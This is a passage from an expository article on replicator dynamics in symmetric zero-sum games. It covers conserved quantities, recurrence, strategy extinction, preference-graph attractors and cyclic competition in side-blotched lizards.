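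Every strategy earns 0 against itself, so p is a symmetric equilibrium exactly when no strategy earns more than 0 against it, that is, when (Ap)ᵢ ≤ 0 for every i. A player who uses such a p, called an *optimal strategy*, cannot lose on average against any opponent.

Considering only symmetric profiles excludes no optimal strategies. Suppose (p, q) is an equilibrium. The row player could copy q and earn 0, so p must earn at least 0 against q. The column player could copy p and earn 0, so q must earn at least 0 against p. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, both earn 0. No strategy then earns more than 0 against q, so (q, q) is an equilibrium, and by the same argument so is (p, p). *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) contains the special case for pure strategies. The argument fails in Hawk-Dove because a player who copies the opponent does not always earn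 the same amount. In that game, (Hawk, Dove) is an equilibrium, but (Hawk, Hawk) and (Dove, Dove) are not.

The diagonal, where the row and column populations are in the same state, leaves out some of the motion possible with two separate populations. Off the diagonal, one population can earn a higher average payoff than the other for a while, which cannot happen when their states are the same. Near the equal mixture in Rock-Paper-Scissors, the average of the two populations' states circles in one direction while the difference between them circles in the other, so the populations do not become alike.

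### Chaos between two players

The motion can be far more complicated when the two players' strategies can differ. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players of Rock, Paper, Scissors who each learn to choose more often whatever has paid off. When the adjustments are small, this learning follows the two-population replicator equation. A win pays 1 and a loss −1, but a tie pays ε to the first player and −ε to the second. In their example, two broadcasters compete for a time slot, and the audience prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. A tie can favour one broadcaster because viewers may prefer its version of the same kind of programme.

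With ε = 0, the game is ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, and the simulated paths wound regularly around doughnut-shaped surfaces, with no sign of chaos. Of the five starting points for which Sato and colleagues report detailed figures, three led to chaos with ε = 0.25 and four with ε = 0.5. In the most sensitive case, a tiny difference between two starting points doubled about every 11 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that nobody could predict which kind a given starting point would produce. Averaged over time, the players still earned their equilibrium payoffs, though with larger swings.

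When ε is not zero, the game is still zero-sum but no longer symmetric, because a tie gives the two players different payoffs. Players who start with the same strategy then drift apart, so the diagonal is no longer invariant. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos describe the work as an analytical proof of chaos under the "(symmetric) replicator dynamics", but the chaos was found numerically, in asymmetric variants of Rock-Paper-Scissors.

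### Which strategies are evolutionarily stable

In a symmetric zero-sum game, a strategy is an ESS exactly when it is pure and beats every other pure strategy.

Suppose p is an ESS and some other strategy q does as well against p as p does, so q·Ap = 0. The stability condition then requires p to earn more than q against q. But q earns 0 against itself, and p earns p·Aq = −q·Ap = 0 against q, so no such q exists. Every other strategy therefore does strictly worse against p, which makes p a strict equilibrium. Strict equilibria are pure, so p is a pure strategy that beats all the others. Conversely, a pure strategy that beats all the others is a strict equilibrium and hence an ESS.

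The same calculation shows that every other optimal strategy p is neutrally stable. If a mutant earns the same payoff as p against p, the two also earn the same payoff against the mutant. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, selection therefore does not stop a population that plays the equal mixture from drifting towards any other strategy.

An ESS becomes rare as the number of strategies grows. If each contest between two of n strategies is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the probability that some strategy beats all the rest, as an ESS must, is n/2ⁿ⁻¹. This is 75% with three strategies, 31% with five and 2% with ten. Most larger games of this kind therefore have no ESS, so evolutionary stability cannot be used to predict where the population goes.

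### The conserved quantity

Suppose that p is an equilibrium that uses every pure strategy. All of them must then earn 0 against it, so Ap = 0. Consider the sum

H(x) = Σ pᵢ ln xᵢ,

which is the logarithm of the product P that appears in the proof that every ESS is asymptotically stable. Since ln xᵢ changes at the rate (Ax)ᵢ, H changes at the rate

Σ pᵢ(Ax)ᵢ = p·Ax = −x·Ap = 0.

H therefore stays constant along every interior path. It is largest at p and falls without limit as any share approaches zero, so a population that starts away from p neither converges to p nor approaches the boundary. The equilibrium is therefore stable but not asymptotically stable.

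Chen and colleagues test for an ESS using a quadratic form with matrix B. In a symmetric zero-sum game, B = 0, so the form is zero everywhere and doesn't push the population towards the equilibrium or away from it.

With three strategies, the states with the same value of H form a closed curve around p. The curve contains no rest point, so the population keeps circling it. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund observed in a 1979 note that in Rock-Paper-Scissors the conserved quantity is equivalent to the product x₁x₂x₃. From the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), where the product is 0.030, every share oscillates between about 18% and 52%. The population completes a small loop in about 10.9 units of time. Larger loops take longer because the population moves slowly near the corners.

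If the stakes are unequal but the game is still zero-sum, the loops stay closed but have a different centre. For example, suppose Paper's win over Rock is worth 2 and the other wins are worth 1. All three strategies then earn zero when the population is one quarter Rock, one quarter Paper and one half Scissors, so the larger payoff for Paper increases the equilibrium share of Scissors. In general, each strategy's equilibrium share is proportional to the stake between the other two.

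### Four or more strategies

A larger game may have several conserved quantities. Knebel and colleagues point out that for every solution v of Av = 0, the product of the shares raised to the powers vᵢ is conserved, though some of these powers may be negative. The number of independent solutions is n minus the rank of A, and the rank is even because A is skew-symmetric. A four-strategy game therefore has either two independent solutions or none, unless all the strategies tie with each other.

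Matching Pennies with roles is an example with two. If each player takes each role half the time, the four strategies form a ring in which each beats the next by 1 and ties with the one opposite:

ẋ₁ = x₁(x₂ − x₄), ẋ₂ = x₂(x₃ − x₁), ẋ₃ = x₃(x₄ − x₂), ẋ₄ = x₄(x₁ − x₃).

Strategies 1 and 3 have equal and opposite per-capita growth rates, so x₁x₃ is constant. The same is true of strategies 2 and 4, so x₂x₄ is also constant. The interior equilibria form the line segment where x₁ = x₃ and x₂ = x₄, and every other interior path is a closed loop. Similar games with roles can have paths that spiral inward or outward, but only if the payoffs are not zero-sum or one role is more common than the other.

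Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, proved that this holds for every four-strategy game of this kind. Unless all four strategies tie, they can all persist exactly when the wins include a cycle and the payoffs satisfy

a₁₂a₃₄ − a₁₃a₂₄ + a₁₄a₂₃ = 0.

In that case every interior state is either an equilibrium or on a loop, and a population displaced from a loop stays near it. Knebel and colleagues had already inferred the loops by counting dimensions. The states form a three-dimensional solid, and two conserved quantities restrict the population to a curve within it. But such a curve could in principle pass through an equilibrium, where the motion would stall. Yin and colleagues show that one can always choose two conserved quantities whose level surfaces are not tangent where they cross and do not cross at any equilibrium,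 so the population keeps moving around a smooth closed curve.

A small change in one payoff can break the equation. If strategy 1's win over strategy 2 in the ring is worth slightly more than 1, the left side is no longer zero, and strategies 2 and 4 both die out, even though the pattern of wins and losses has not changed.

With five strategies, there is usually only one conserved quantity, so the path lies on a three-dimensional surface and need not close. The dynamic still has a weaker property called *recurrence*, which means that from almost every starting point, the population returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, proved that the dynamic is recurrent in a symmetric zero-sum game if and only if the game has an interior equilibrium.

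The proof uses a theorem that Henri Poincaré developed for the motion of planets. Recurrence follows if the paths stay within bounds and the flow preserves volume. The conserved quantity H provides the bounds, since it keeps the population away from the boundary. For the volume, take the logarithms of the ratios between shares as coordinates. Under any single-population replicator equation, a small volume of states in these coordinates grows at the rate

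Σ aᵢᵢxᵢ − x·Ax,

the average payoff that animals would get against their own type minus the average payoff they actually get. Both are zero in a symmetric zero-sum game.

An earlier recurrence theorem covered two-player zero-sum games, but only for almost all starting profiles. As Boone and Piliouras note, the symmetric profiles, in which both players use the same mixed strategy, have zero volume within the set of all profiles, so the theorem could hold even if recurrence failed at every one of them. The single-population game therefore needed its own proof. Recurrence also does not bound how long a return takes.

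### Time averages

Although the population itself does not settle down, its average over time does approach equilibrium. Let x̄ be the average state from time 0 to T, and suppose that every strategy is present at the start. Since ln xᵢ changes at the rate (Ax)ᵢ, integrating and dividing by T gives

(Ax̄)ᵢ = [ln xᵢ(T) − ln xᵢ(0)]/T ≤ ln(1/xᵢ(0))/T.

The inequality holds because no share exceeds 1, so its logarithm is never positive. The right side goes to zero as T grows, so in the limit no strategy earns more than 0 against the average state, which is the condition for an equilibrium. If the game has only one equilibrium, the average state converges to it. In Rock-Paper-Scissors starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), no strategy earns more than 0.016 against the average state over the first 100 units of time.

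The proof requires the average payoff to be zero at every moment, so it fails in the versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose paths spiral outwards. It does not require an interior equilibrium.

If a game has many equilibria, different paths can have different averages. In the four-strategy games of Yin and colleagues, the average over each loop lies on the segment of equilibria, but where on the segment depends on the loop. Biggar and Shames count the convergence of averages among the most famous classical results on the dynamic, but stress that it does not describe the population's day-to-day behaviour. For example, in Rock-Paper-Scissors a population can average one third Rock without ever being near the equal mixture.

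### Which strategies die out

Some versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors add a fourth option, Well, which beats Rock and Scissors but loses to Paper. The only equilibrium plays Paper, Scissors and Well with probability ⅓ each. Rock beats Scissors but loses to Paper and Well, so its expected payoff against this mixture is −⅓.

Let p be this equilibrium. The sum Σ pᵢ ln xᵢ, which now leaves out Rock, again changes at the rate −x·Ap. Since only Rock earns less than 0 against p, this rate is one third of Rock's share, so the sum rises while any Rock players remain. But it can never exceed its value at p. If all four strategies start with equal shares, the sum can rise by at most ln(4/3), so Rock's share, added up over all future time, is at most 3 ln(4/3), or about 0.86. Because the share changes at a limited speed, this total would be infinite if the share kept returning to any fixed positive level,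 so the share must go to zero. The time averages show that, in the long run, it shrinks by a factor of e about every three units of time.

Paper, Scissors and Well all survive, because the sum would fall if any of their shares went to zero. In general, the population approaches a loop on which only these three strategies remain.

The argument shows that in every symmetric zero-sum game, any strategy that earns less than 0 against some equilibrium strategy dies out if all strategies are present at the start. Boone and Piliouras state the result in terms of supports, so that a strategy dies out if it is not in the support of any equilibrium strategy. The two versions agree because, by a theorem of T. E. S. Raghavan, any such strategy earns less than 0 against at least one equilibrium strategy. The survivors are therefore exactly the strategies in the support of some equilibrium strategy. Which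 strategies survive depends on the sizes of the payoffs, whereas the attractor that Biggar and Shames identify depends only on which strategy wins in each pair.

### Why an odd number usually survives

Three strategies survive in Rock-Paper-Scissors, and three still survive when Well is added. If a symmetric zero-sum game has a unique optimal strategy, that strategy's support contains an odd number of pure strategies. Brandl (2016) proves this in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* and credits Irving Kaplansky with an early version from 1945.

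The reason is again that a skew-symmetric matrix has even rank. Let p be the only optimal strategy, suppose it uses an even number k of pure strategies, and let K be the payoff matrix among those k. Each of them earns 0 against p, so Kv = 0 has a nonzero solution. The number of independent solutions is k minus the rank of K, which is even, so there are at least two. We can therefore add a small multiple of a second solution to p and rescale, and the k strategies will still earn 0 against the new mixture. By Raghavan's theorem, the unused strategies earn less than 0 against p, and they still do after a small enough shift. The new mixture is therefore also optimal, which contradicts the uniqueness of p.

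An even number can survive only if the game has infinitely many equilibria, and this requires an exact coincidence in the payoffs. Brandl shows that if the payoffs come from a suitable random distribution, for example if they are independent and normally distributed around zero, every odd set of strategies is equally likely to be the support. The probability is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for each set, which gives the following chances:

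| Strategies in the game | One survives | Three survive | Five survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 75% | 25% | – |
| **4** | 50% | 50% | – |
| **5** | 31% | 63% | 6% |

*Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) has an example of how a tiny change in payoffs can turn an even number of survivors into an odd one:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
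| **1** | 0 | t | −1 | 2 |
| **2** | −t | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| **3** | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If t = 0, strategies 1 and 2 tie, and any mixture of the two is optimal if each has a probability of at least one third. Strategies 3 and 4 die out. If t is positive, however small, strategy 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. The only optimal strategy is then (2, 1, t, 0)/(3 + t), and strategies 1, 2 and 3 survive. With t = 0.03, strategy 3 has an average share of about 1%.

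### Separate steps

The closed loops depend on continuous time. Suppose that the population changes in steps, with each share multiplied by 1 + (Ax)ᵢ. In the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), Rock earns −0.1, Paper 0.3 and Scissors −0.2, so the next state is

(0.5 × 0.9, 0.3 × 1.3, 0.2 × 0.8) = (0.45, 0.39, 0.16).

The product of the shares falls from 0.030 to 0.028, which puts the population on a larger loop. After ten steps the product is 0.0018 and Paper's share is below 1%. In continuous time, no share would fall below 17%.

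Smaller steps do not prevent this. With step size δ, H changes in one step by

Σ pᵢ ln(1 + δ(Ax)ᵢ) ≤ ln(1 + δ p·Ax) = ln 1 = 0.

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. It is strict unless the population is at an equilibrium. H therefore falls at every step from any other interior state, and the population moves towards the boundary.

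The step size determines how fast this happens. Hofbauer shows in *Game Dynamics* that if the continuous motion near equilibrium is a pure rotation at angular speed ω, each step of size δ multiplies a small deviation by √(1 + δ²ω²), which is always greater than 1. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, ω is 1/√3. With δ = 1, a full turn takes 12 steps and makes the deviation 5.6 times as large. With δ = 0.1, the deviation grows by about 20% per turn, and with δ = 0.01, by about 2%. For small steps, the closed loops therefore describe a few turns well, but not the long run.

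The outward drift also does not depend on which of the usual discrete models one chooses. The reproductive and imitative versions differ only in how they use the average payoff, which is zero here, so the two are identical. Multiplicative weights lowers H at every step by

ln Σ xᵢe^(δ(Ax)ᵢ),

which is positive away from equilibrium. From (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with δ = 1, the product again falls to 0.028. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved the corresponding result for two players. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, the algorithm converges to the boundary at any constant step size, although some researchers had expected it to behave like the replicator dynamic. Boone and Piliouras add that small volumes of states expand under the algorithm and that its paths are chaotic.

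The population's time average may never converge, because the population spends longer and longer near each corner as it approaches the boundary. Ladra (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Zero-sum Games with Degenerate Payoff Matrix and Bisexual Population*, describes such a failure in a discrete model with two sexes that corresponds to Rock-Paper-Scissors. Under multiplicative weights with step size δ and payoffs between −1 and 1, however, no strategy earns more than δ/2 against the average in the long run, so the average is nearly an equilibrium when the steps are small.

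Akin and Losert (1984), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-sum games*, studied the continuous and discrete equations together. They concluded that, because a slight change to the equations usually destroys conserved quantities, systems with such quantities are appropriate only when conservation is essential to the theory, not when it is an accident of how someone built the model. One application they considered was *gene conversion*, in which one version of a gene overwrites another within a cell. This is zero-sum because every copy that one version gains is a copy that the other loses. They agreed with Thomas Nagylaki's decision to model it in discrete time.

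By this standard, the zero average payoff is a more realistic prediction than the closed loops. It follows directly from one type replacing another, and it also holds in discrete time. The loops depend on both replacement and infinitely small steps. A different way of taking steps can preserve recurrence. Boone and Piliouras cite a learning algorithm for two-player zero-sum games based on the leapfrog method, which physicists use to simulate planetary orbits without a steady gain or loss of energy. But this algorithm was designed to conserve a quantity, so it isn't evidence that animals or people do the same.

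Finite populations also drift off their loops by chance. Knebel and colleagues simulated five species with N individuals in total and varied the strength of one interaction. The average time until the first extinction grew in proportion to N at the exact value for which all five species coexist in the continuous equation, but only with the logarithm of N at other values.

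## What the pattern of wins and losses alone determines

The sizes of the payoffs in a symmetric zero-sum game determine which strategies survive. Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that knowing only which strategy wins in each pair is enough for a coarser prediction. They record this information in a *preference graph*, a diagram of nodes and arrows without numbers.

### From pairs of strategies to single strategies

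In an ordinary two-player game, the nodes of the graph are the pure profiles. Two profiles are *comparable* if they differ in only one player's strategy, and an arrow leads to the profile that this player prefers. If the player is indifferent, arrows run both ways. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, arrows lead from (Hawk, Hawk) and (Dove, Dove) to both (Hawk, Dove) and (Dove, Hawk). No arrow leaves these last two profiles, which are the strict equilibria. In Matching Pennies, the four profiles form a ring because whoever is losing prefers to switch.

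Rock-Paper-Scissors has nine profiles and 18 arrows under this definition. But no arrow connects (Rock, Rock) and (Paper, Paper), because they differ in both players' strategies, so the definition doesn't help describe a population that stays on the diagonal. For symmetric zero-sum games, Biggar and Shames therefore use one node for each strategy, compare every two strategies, and draw an arrow from the loser to the winner. If there are no ties, the result is a *tournament*, a graph with exactly one arrow between every two nodes. The tournament for Rock-Paper-Scissors has three nodes and three arrows.

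These arrows describe what happens when only two types are present. In a population of i-players and j-players,

ẋᵢ = aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

so the winner takes over. A single arrow would not be enough for Hawk-Dove, where each type spreads when it is rare.

In their survey *Preference graphs*, Biggar and Shames (2025) justify the smaller graph by noting that "many dynamics, including the replicator, are restricted to symmetric profiles" in these games. They cite *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) for this, although that paper contains neither the replicator equation nor a zero-sum game. The definitions in their 2023 paper justify the smaller graph better, because they give a symmetric game a single underlying population. They also trace the replicator dynamic to the 1973 paper in the survey, whereas Chen and colleagues credit Taylor and Jonker.

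### The attractor theorem

A *sink component* of a finite graph is a group of nodes that no arrow leaves and that contains no smaller such group. From any node, at least one sink component can be reached by following arrows. Within a sink component, every member can be reached from every other in the same way. A tournament has only one sink component, because the arrow between members of two different ones would have to leave one of them. Each member of the sink component beats every strategy outside it.

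The component is easy to find. If there are no ties, the strategy with the most wins must belong to it. We start with that strategy, add every strategy that beats a member, and repeat until there are none left to add.

Biggar and Shames define an *attractor* as an asymptotically stable set that the dynamic maps onto itself and that contains no smaller such set. They prove that a symmetric zero-sum game has exactly one attractor under the replicator dynamic. It consists of all mixtures of the strategies in the sink component, and every interior path converges to it.

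If one strategy beats all the others, the component has one member, and the attractor is the game's ESS. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with an added fourth strategy that loses to the other three, the attractor is the triangle of populations without the fourth. If a chain of arrows passes through every strategy and returns to its start, the attractor is the whole space of states, so the theorem rules out no states. This is common in large games. When each contest is equally likely to go either way, the probability that the component contains every strategy is 25% for three strategies, 38% for four, 53% for five and 96% for ten.

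### The proof for one population

Let H be the sink component and X the total share of the population that uses strategies in H. Each share grows at a rate equal to its own payoff, so

Ẋ = Σₕ xₕ(Ax)ₕ = Σₕ Σ_q aₕ_q xₕx_q,

where h runs over H and q over all strategies. When q is also in H, each pair appears twice with opposite signs, because what one member wins from another the other loses. These terms cancel. What remains is the sum over members h and outsiders q, and every aₕ_q in it is positive. X therefore rises whenever members and outsiders are both present.

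The sizes of the payoffs affect only the speed. If every member beats every outsider by at least m, then

Ẋ ≥ mX(1 − X),

so the ratio of outsiders to members shrinks at least as fast as e^(−mt). With m = 0.1, outsiders who start as half the population fall below 1% within 46 units of time. Payoffs between two members have no effect on this bound, nor do payoffs between two outsiders. The cancellation depends on the game being zero-sum. In other games, a contest between two members could lower or raise their combined share.

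This shows that the set of mixtures is asymptotically stable, but an attractor must also contain no smaller asymptotically stable set. Biggar and Shames prove that it contains none by using conservation of volume, which rules out an asymptotically stable set that lies wholly in the interior. Any asymptotically stable set must therefore reach the boundary, where the same argument applies to the game with fewer strategies. Repeating the argument shows that the set contains a pure strategy. It must then contain every strategy that beats this one, because a small share of the winning strategy takes over a population playing the losing one. Following the arrows from each strategy to those that beat it shows that the set contains all of H. If the set contained all the edges of a triangle but not its whole interior, the missing part would contain a set that repels in every direction, which conservation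 of volume also rules out. The same reasoning applies to larger groups of strategies.

### A strategy that dies out inside the attractor

Suppose we add to Rock-Paper-Scissors a strategy D that beats Rock by 0.1 and loses to Paper and Scissors by 1:

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
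| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **D** | 0.1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The equal mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors is an equilibrium, and D earns −1.9/3, or about −0.63, against it. D therefore dies out along every interior path. Yet the arrows Rock → D → Paper → Scissors → Rock pass through all four strategies, so the attractor is the whole space, including the population in which everyone plays D.

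A population that is nearly all Rock shows why the smaller set without D is not an attractor. Suppose D starts at 1%, and Paper and Scissors start at one in 10²² each. Because strategies that beat D are so rare, D grows at the expense of Rock and makes up half the population after 46 units of time. Paper grows much faster, since it beats both Rock and D by 1, but it has only reached 1% by then. Paper soon overtakes D, and D eventually disappears.

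D can start from a far smaller share and still grow to any share below 100%, provided Paper and Scissors are initially rare enough. Populations arbitrarily close to the set without D can therefore move far away from it before they return. Every interior path converges to the set, but the set is not asymptotically stable, because that also requires populations that start close enough to stay close. If Paper and Scissors are absent altogether, D takes over and the population never returns.

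A quantity from the proof of extinction, the average of the logarithms of the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors, explains how both facts can hold. It rises at a rate of 0.63 times D's share and has a maximum, which limits D's share added up over all future time. The limit is 0.45 from equal shares of the four strategies and about 52 from the start near Rock. It grows without bound as the initial shares of Paper and Scissors approach zero, so no single limit holds for all starting points, even though D always dies out.

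The detour happens only if Paper starts out extremely rare. Even if Paper starts at one in a million, D rises only from 1% to about 3%. In a finite population, however, Paper can be missing entirely, and D then takes over from Rock until a mutation brings Paper back. If mutations are rare enough for this to happen, the arrows describe a plausible order in which strategies take over.

### What the arrows leave undetermined

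Changing the size of D's win over Rock doesn't change the arrows, but it can change which strategies survive. If the win is worth w, D dies out when w is below 2, while Paper dies out and D survives when w is above 2. With w = 3, for example, the equilibrium is one fifth Rock, three fifths Scissors and one fifth D, and Paper earns −1/5 against it. When w is exactly 2, Yin and colleagues' condition for coexistence holds, and all four strategies survive. The attractor is the whole space in every case.

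Biggar and Shames conclude that, in the long run, only preferences dictate the outcome of the game. This is right if "outcome" means the attractor, but not if it means which strategies remain. The graph still restricts the possible survivors, because the strategies that an equilibrium uses must lie in the sink component, and each must be reachable from every other by following arrows among them. For example, Rock, Paper and D can never be the three survivors, since Paper beats both others.

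They also argue that the graph is more reliable than the payoffs, which are hard to measure. A biologist may know that one type of animal displaces another without knowing by how much. But the attractor is sensitive to mistakes about which strategy wins. If D lost to Rock by 0.1 instead of winning by 0.1, the attractor would shrink from the whole space to the triangle without D, although in both games D dies out from every interior starting point.

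### Small errors and chain recurrence

The larger set is the right prediction if small errors can accumulate. A *pseudo-orbit* from one state to another follows the dynamic for long stretches, with a tiny jump between each stretch and the next. A state is *chain recurrent* if a pseudo-orbit leads from it back to itself however long we require the stretches to be and however small the jumps. Biggar and Shames quote an illustration by Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras, in which Alice computes a path and Bob manipulates her computer's rounding errors. The starting point is chain recurrent if, no matter how precise her computer is, Bob can convince her that she is on a cycle.

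Suppose the population in the game with D circles among Rock, Paper and Scissors. Tiny jumps can gradually widen its loop until it passes very close to the Rock corner. One more jump can then replace the last traces of Paper and Scissors with a trace of D, and D takes over. Pseudo-orbits connect every state in this game to every other.

In general, Biggar and Shames show that the mixtures of strategies in H form the game's only *sink chain component*. Pseudo-orbits connect any two mixtures in H but never leave it. An exact path may settle in a much smaller region of H, but even arbitrarily small errors can move a path out of any region smaller than H.

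### Games with two distinct players

The theorem also holds for zero-sum games in which the two players have different roles, each with its own population. To prove this, Biggar and Shames use a construction that David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker attributed to John von Neumann in 1950. Two people play the game twice, and each takes the row role once and the column role once. A strategy in the new game is a pair p = (p₁, p₂), where p₁ is the choice as row player and p₂ the choice as column player. If M contains the row player's payoffs, p earns against q

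S(p, q) = M(p₁, q₂) − M(q₁, p₂).

Exchanging p and q reverses the sign, so this *von Neumann symmetrisation* is a symmetric zero-sum game. It is the symmetrised game described earlier for contests with roles, except that it adds the payoffs from the two roles instead of averaging them.

In Matching Pennies, let the row player win if the coins match, and write HT for "Heads as row player, Tails as column player". When HT meets HH, it wins as row player because both coins show Heads, and it wins as column player because the coins differ. HT therefore beats HH by 2. Similarly, TT beats HT, TH beats TT, and HH beats TH, while HH ties with TT and HT ties with TH. The wins form the same ring as the preference graph of Matching Pennies, with the four strategies in place of the four profiles.

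The two games also have matching dynamics. Let x and y be the states of the row and column populations, and let z_p = x_{p₁}y_{p₂} be the probability that a random pair plays the profile p. The growth rate of z_p is the sum of the growth rates of its two factors. The average payoffs cancel, because one population's gain is the other's loss, which leaves

ż_p = z_p[(My)_{p₁} − (Mᵀx)_{p₂}] = z_p(Sz)_p.

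This is the one-population equation for the larger game.

The larger game also includes comparisons between profiles that differ in both players' choices. These can make its sink component larger than that of the original game, and a profile q outside the original component may even beat a profile h inside it. Biggar and Shames solve this by grouping q and h with the two profiles that combine their choices, (q₁, h₂) and (h₁, q₂). Since the two populations choose independently, z_q z_h equals the product of the shares of the other two. Any negative term therefore has the same weight as a second term, and their sum is positive. The total probability of the profiles in the sink component again always rises.

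The attractor consists of the mixed-strategy pairs (x, y) under which every profile that could occur belongs to the component. In one of their examples, each player has options a, b and c, and the component contains every profile except (a, a). At equilibrium, both players mix b and c. If the row player's payoff at (a, c) rises from 3 to 4, the row player mixes a and c instead. This change reverses no arrow, so the attractor stays the same.

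### Attractors beyond zero-sum games

Biggar and Shames had shown in other work that every attractor of a game with separate populations contains at least one sink component, whether or not the game is zero-sum. A finite game therefore has finitely many attractors. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink component and, more strongly, that the attractors are exactly the sets of mixtures within the sink components.

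Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved both conjectures. Their three-player counterexample contains a block in which each player has two options. Let a be the profile in which all three use the first option, and b the profile in which all three use the second. If each player uses the second option with the same probability w, the replicator equation for their chosen payoffs is

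ẇ = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)².

This is never negative. A population near a moves to the midpoint, w = ½, and from just beyond the midpoint it moves on to b. Any attractor that contains a therefore also contains b. The different sink components that a and b belong to thus share one attractor, although no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. A more complicated construction gives the same result for two players.

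The escape from a is possible because a is a *local source*, a state inside the component from which every player gains by switching to any option not in use, within some block of the game that extends outside the component. A component with a local source is never an attractor by itself. For two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a condition that guarantees an attractor. In every two-by-two block with exactly three profiles in the component, the two players' gains from switching alone at the profile diagonally opposite the fourth must not add up to more than zero. Every two-player zero-sum game meets this condition.

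Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, proved that a sink component consisting of a single cycle is always an attractor, regardless of payoff sizes or the number of players. The best-known case is a game that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1964. Its usual form resembles Rock-Paper-Scissors, but the payoff is 2 for a win, 1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Its sink component is a cycle of the six profiles in which the players choose differently.

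In Shapley's game, the equal mixture attracts a single population, but two populations that start with slightly different mixtures spiral away from it towards the six-profile cycle, which has no counterpart on the diagonal. Results about attractors for separate populations therefore do not necessarily hold for one population playing the same symmetric game.

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, extended the analysis to a broad family of learning rules that includes the replicator dynamic. They showed that preferences are enough to determine whether a set is stable when the set is a block, which consists of all combinations of a chosen subset of each player's options. If the game has no ties, the set of mixtures over a block is asymptotically stable exactly when no arrow leaves the block.

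For other sets, payoffs can matter. Abbadi and colleagues give a game with three players and two options each, so the mixed profiles form a cube. The only proper subset of profiles that no arrow leaves spans three faces of the cube. Near the centre of the top face, the third player gains by moving down before the other two have moved towards another of the three faces. The population therefore moves away from the three faces, even when every option is in use at the start.

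There is also a sufficient condition for stability that works for any number of players. It compares a profile inside the set with one outside it, and adds up the gain each player would get by switching alone from their choice in the first to their choice in the second. If the sum is negative for every such pair, the set's mixtures are an attractor. The condition is easy to check but not necessary, because some stable sets fail it.

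Biggar and Papadimitriou conjectured that whenever a sink component is not an attractor, a local source is responsible. The counterexample by Abbadi and colleagues has no local source among its pure profiles, but the centre of the top face is a mixed local source, so the conjecture remains open.

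## Cyclic competition in lizards, bacteria and people

In any game like Rock-Paper-Scissors, the pattern of wins determines which way a population should circle. Under the replicator equation, the circles shrink if the product of the rewards for winning is larger than the product of the penalties for losing, and grow if it is smaller. In zero-sum games the two products are equal and the population follows closed loops, but biological payoffs are rarely zero-sum, because the winner of a fight may get hurt and making a toxin uses energy that nobody gains. Under the equation, most real cycles should therefore either fade or carry the population towards the loss of a type, unless weather or chance keeps disturbing it.

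### Side-blotched lizards

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and defend large territories. Blue males defend smaller ones and guard their females closely. Yellow males have no territory and sneak matings with other males' females. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively studied one population on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. They described it in *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), part of which Hilbe (2025) reproduces in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*. From 1991 they mapped the home ranges of between 62 and 127 males a year and counted the females each male had to himself or shared.

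Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The effects of neighbours fit this order. In 1992, yellow males had 0.23 more females to themselves and 0.54 more shared females for each orange neighbour. In 1993, orange males had 1.10 more females to themselves for each blue neighbour. Blue males had 0.25 more shared females for each yellow neighbour. A model with payoffs estimated from the field data also predicted oscillations.

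The study gives good evidence of cyclic competition but little evidence about the replicator equation in particular. Almost any rule under which successful types increase predicts the same order, and one cycle can't show whether later cycles will be larger or smaller. Some estimates also rest on few encounters, since in 1993 the average orange male had only 0.09 blue neighbours.

In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (2017), Friedman, Magnani and colleagues fitted the discrete replicator equation to longer records. These were counts from the original population up to 2013 and from three others that researchers had started in 1999 with an excess of orange, blue or yellow. The estimated payoffs form a cycle, but each type also does worst when its own type is common. If the payoffs stayed fixed, the population would therefore spiral into a mixture of 38% orange, 40%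 blue and 22% yellow, taking at most five to eight years even from an extreme start.

Friedman and colleagues attribute the continuing oscillations to heat and population density, which shift the payoffs from year to year and move the equilibrium. In many years one type is absent from the equilibrium. Shared weather would also explain why the three experimental populations, which started out of phase, synchronized with the original one within ten generations. However, Friedman and colleagues assume the replicator equation and do not test it against an alternative. The full model also has 25 free parameters, which is a lot for about 65 year-to-year changes.

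### The genetics of the three colours

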